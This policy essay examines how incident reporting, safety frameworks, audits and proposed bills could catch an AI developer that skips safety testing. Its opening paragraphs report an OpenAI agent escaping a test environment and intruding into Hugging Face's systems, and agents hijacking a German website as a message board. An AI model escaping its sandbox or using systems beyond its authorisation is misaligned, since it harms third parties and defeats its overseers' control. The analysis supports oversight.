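Even a serious breach may not qualify. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent using two of OpenAI's models, one of them an unreleased prototype, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility on July 21. The breach caused no known deaths or injuries, so only the fourth category could apply. Lawyers could argue for or against applying it because the agent was being tested on its hacking skills.

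Companies can also take much longer to discover an incident than to report it. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website and used it as a message board. The public found out on September 4. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. If they found out in early August, discovery took at least two months, and New York's shorter deadline would have saved only 12 days. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the incident to California, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

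The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's July admission, would not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. It would require incident reports within 15 days and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the company does not offer to others. The FRONTIER Act, another bill from July, defined incidents more broadly. Three of its four kinds of incident required no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

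### Signs before an incident

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. If a company skips a test it promised in its framework, it breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong. If it weakens the framework, it has to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. California can therefore see when a company lowers its written standards, for instance because of a rival, but can't easily see when a company ignores them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

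Officials get some information about models before release. A large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. A company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, so officials would have to treat a missing or thin summary as a warning. The company can wait to publish its test results until it makes the model available to others, so the public may not learn about the tests before then.

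SB 53 does not require companies to report large training runs, but the EU's AI Act in effect does. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing power in advance, they can give notice before training ends. Officials then know which model to examine, but not whether the developer has skipped a test. The Commission can request documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it. However, the Act covers models on the European market and largely excludes those that a company uses only for its own research.

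The US government tests some models before release, but companies take part voluntarily. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a framework in which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. But *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models that month, and that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June, and Axios reported on July 8 that OpenAI had permission for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that this turned government approval into an established practice. Officials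 can therefore already hold back a release without a safety law, though members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls.

Mandatory testing could still be weak if the testers are short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release theirs if CAISI missed its deadline. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November, has a similar gap. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, but the developer could release it if the review wasn't finished in time. Under such rules, companies that released models faster than the testing agency could evaluate them would escape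 some of the testing.

Employees may notice a shortcut on the day it happens. CalMatters (2025) reports that SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out many others who might notice a skipped test, such as the engineers who train the model. Even employees with legal protection may not feel safe speaking up. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, one of whom said they believed it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

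Audits are more systematic but slow. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The auditor can see unredacted documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says auditors must also be free of financial conflicts. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did when their auditors reported false figures.

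Some audits may begin sooner. The White House has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). However, the September accord that provides for such audits is voluntary.

### How the delays compare with the pace of new models

Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9, 2026, seven weeks apart. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, eight weeks after the government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, and was rolling out GPT-6.1 Astra by late September. The next table uses an assumed interval of seven weeks between a company's model releases.

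| Source of information | Longest delay | New models from one company in that time |
|---|---|---|
| New York incident report | 72 hours | 0.1 |
| EU notice of a very large model | 2 weeks | 0.3 |
| California incident report | 15 days | 0.3 |
| Federal review before release | 30 days | 0.6 |
| California summary of internal risks | 3 months | 2 |
| Illinois audit, including 30 days to submit the report | 13 months | 8 |

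The reporting deadlines are short enough for governments to keep up with new models, but they apply only once a company discovers an incident. The methods that could reveal a shortcut before it causes harm are slower. If a company skipped a test just after its Illinois audit, it could release about eight more models before the state received the next audit report.

The number of releases also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the July breach. A company can use a model in its own research for months before the release that triggers most public reports. If four months pass before release, California should get at least one summary of internal risks, but the public might see no test results until the model is released.

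### One shortcut under each law

Suppose Alder is trying to build an automated AI researcher. Its published framework promises several weeks of tests before using any new model in its own research. From January 1, 2027, it skips those tests and works 1.5 times as fast as a rival working safely. The rival would finish on March 1, 2028, the month OpenAI is aiming for, while Alder would finish around October 10, 2027. If a government could slow Alder to half the rival's speed, but no further, it would have to act by August 1, 2027, halfway through the rival's 14 months of work, for the rival to catch up.

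Alder sells the first untested model to the public, including in Europe, on May 1. No accident happens before October. The table includes the two federal bills as if they were already fully in force.

| Law or bill | What could reveal the shortcut | When | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports in California and New York | Nothing, because there is no incident | Never | Nothing |
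| California's internal-risk summaries | A missing or thin assessment | About April 1, 2027 | Seek a fine |
| California's release reports | Missing test results | May 1, 2027 | Seek a fine |
| Illinois audits | A comparison of Alder's records with its framework | 2028 | Seek a fine |
| EU AI Act | The Commission's questions about a model it knows of | Probably around May 1, 2027 | Fine Alder or take the model off the European market |
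| MONITOR Act | The application to release the model | Before May 1, 2027 | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside Alder | January 1, 2027 | Block internal use and limit the pace of development |

California could get its first sign four months before the August deadline but couldn't slow Alder down. The EU and the MONITOR Act could cost Alder some sales, but Alder could still use the model to build the automated researcher, and in a short race the prize matters far more than sales. Only the SAFE AI Act would apply to the research itself.

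But that bill would take effect too late for this race. Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, the evaluators would start work in July 2028, almost nine months after Alder had finished. Illinois's first audits would also be too late. If safe development took five years instead of 14 months, the deadline for slowing Alder to half the safe speed would move to the middle of 2029, and both the bill and the Illinois audits could help.

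The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a company would take effect almost immediately, but federal officials would need a reason to use it. SB 53 allows California to share incident reports and employees' reports with the federal government, but it does not mention sharing the summaries of internal risks, which are the earliest official sign in this example. Until the evaluators arrived, the government might depend on an Alder employee coming forward.

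### Proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires AI companies to test frontier models, report incidents or slow down. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

- The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
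- The revised FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

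The SAFE AI draft is also the only one of the three that deals directly with speed. It would let CAISI require a company to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs such as computing power. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research.

In Gan's model, a common pace, which is similar to a speed limit, lowered the chance of catastrophe far more than extra safety work did. A speed limit would be hard to enforce by watching releases, because a company could improve its internal models quickly and release weaker ones. The limit would therefore depend on the evaluators inside the company. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a cap on resources can make the eventual system more dangerous.

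The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That standard may be hard to apply to a company that skips tests, since those tests would have shown how large the risk was.

Anthropic's own draft bill would make a halt harder to obtain. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could seek one, and only from a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Amodei's outline of November 30 goes further.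 It includes risk assessments before training or internal use, evaluators with employee-like access and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. Under a ban, officials would not have to decide how fast development can safely go, but they would still have to detect violations.

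None of these proposals is likely to take effect quickly. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but the Associated Press notes in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that President Donald Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and he can veto bills.

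### Objections to early intervention

Many people doubt that a government can judge the danger early enough. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act too soon may lock in rules that don't work, but officials who wait may leave society exposed to serious harm. In the models, slowing companies when the risk is low can also do damage.

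SB 53 partly avoids this problem, because officials don't have to decide how dangerous a model is to see that a company skipped a test it had promised. *Trust but Verify* also suggests that the reports could give governments better evidence for later rules. But companies write their own frameworks, so a company that promises little can do little without breaking the law, and competition may push all of them to promise less.

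Officials need to judge the risk before they stop a model entirely, but they would need less proof to require the company to run the missing tests before using the model any further. If the tests found no problems, the company would have lost a few weeks, most of which it had gained by skipping the tests. None of the state laws lets officials impose this requirement.

Critics also suspect that safety rules protect the leading AI companies. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many of these companies' worries are sincere. But von Thun points out that cheaper open-weight models threaten their business, so they may gain from rules that burden these competitors.

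The state laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects small companies, but it could also exempt a well-funded company that tries to build the most powerful AI without selling much along the way. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $32 billion with only about 320 words on its website. If a company like that stayed below the revenue threshold, California would require neither a safety framework nor summaries of internal risks. Judging by the race models, such a company would be especially tempted to take shortcuts, because it has little income to lose and depends almost entirely on winning the race. The framework behind Anthropic's bill would close most of this gap by also covering developers that build very large models and spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

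Companies abroad are the remaining difficulty. The state laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in those states, which includes practically every major developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But a state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the US, and it couldn't place an evaluator in a laboratory in Beijing.

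How much this matters depends on whom a government slows. If it holds back one unsafe American company while others continue at a safe speed, the country's lead over foreign developers may hardly change. Limiting all American companies would shrink that lead more. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are roughly four months behind the leading models. A general delay much longer than that could let their developers catch up, unless they depend on copying the leaders and would therefore slow down too. The US can also slow foreign developers without inspecting their laboratories, by restricting their access to advanced chips, but this would slow careful companies as much as careless ones.
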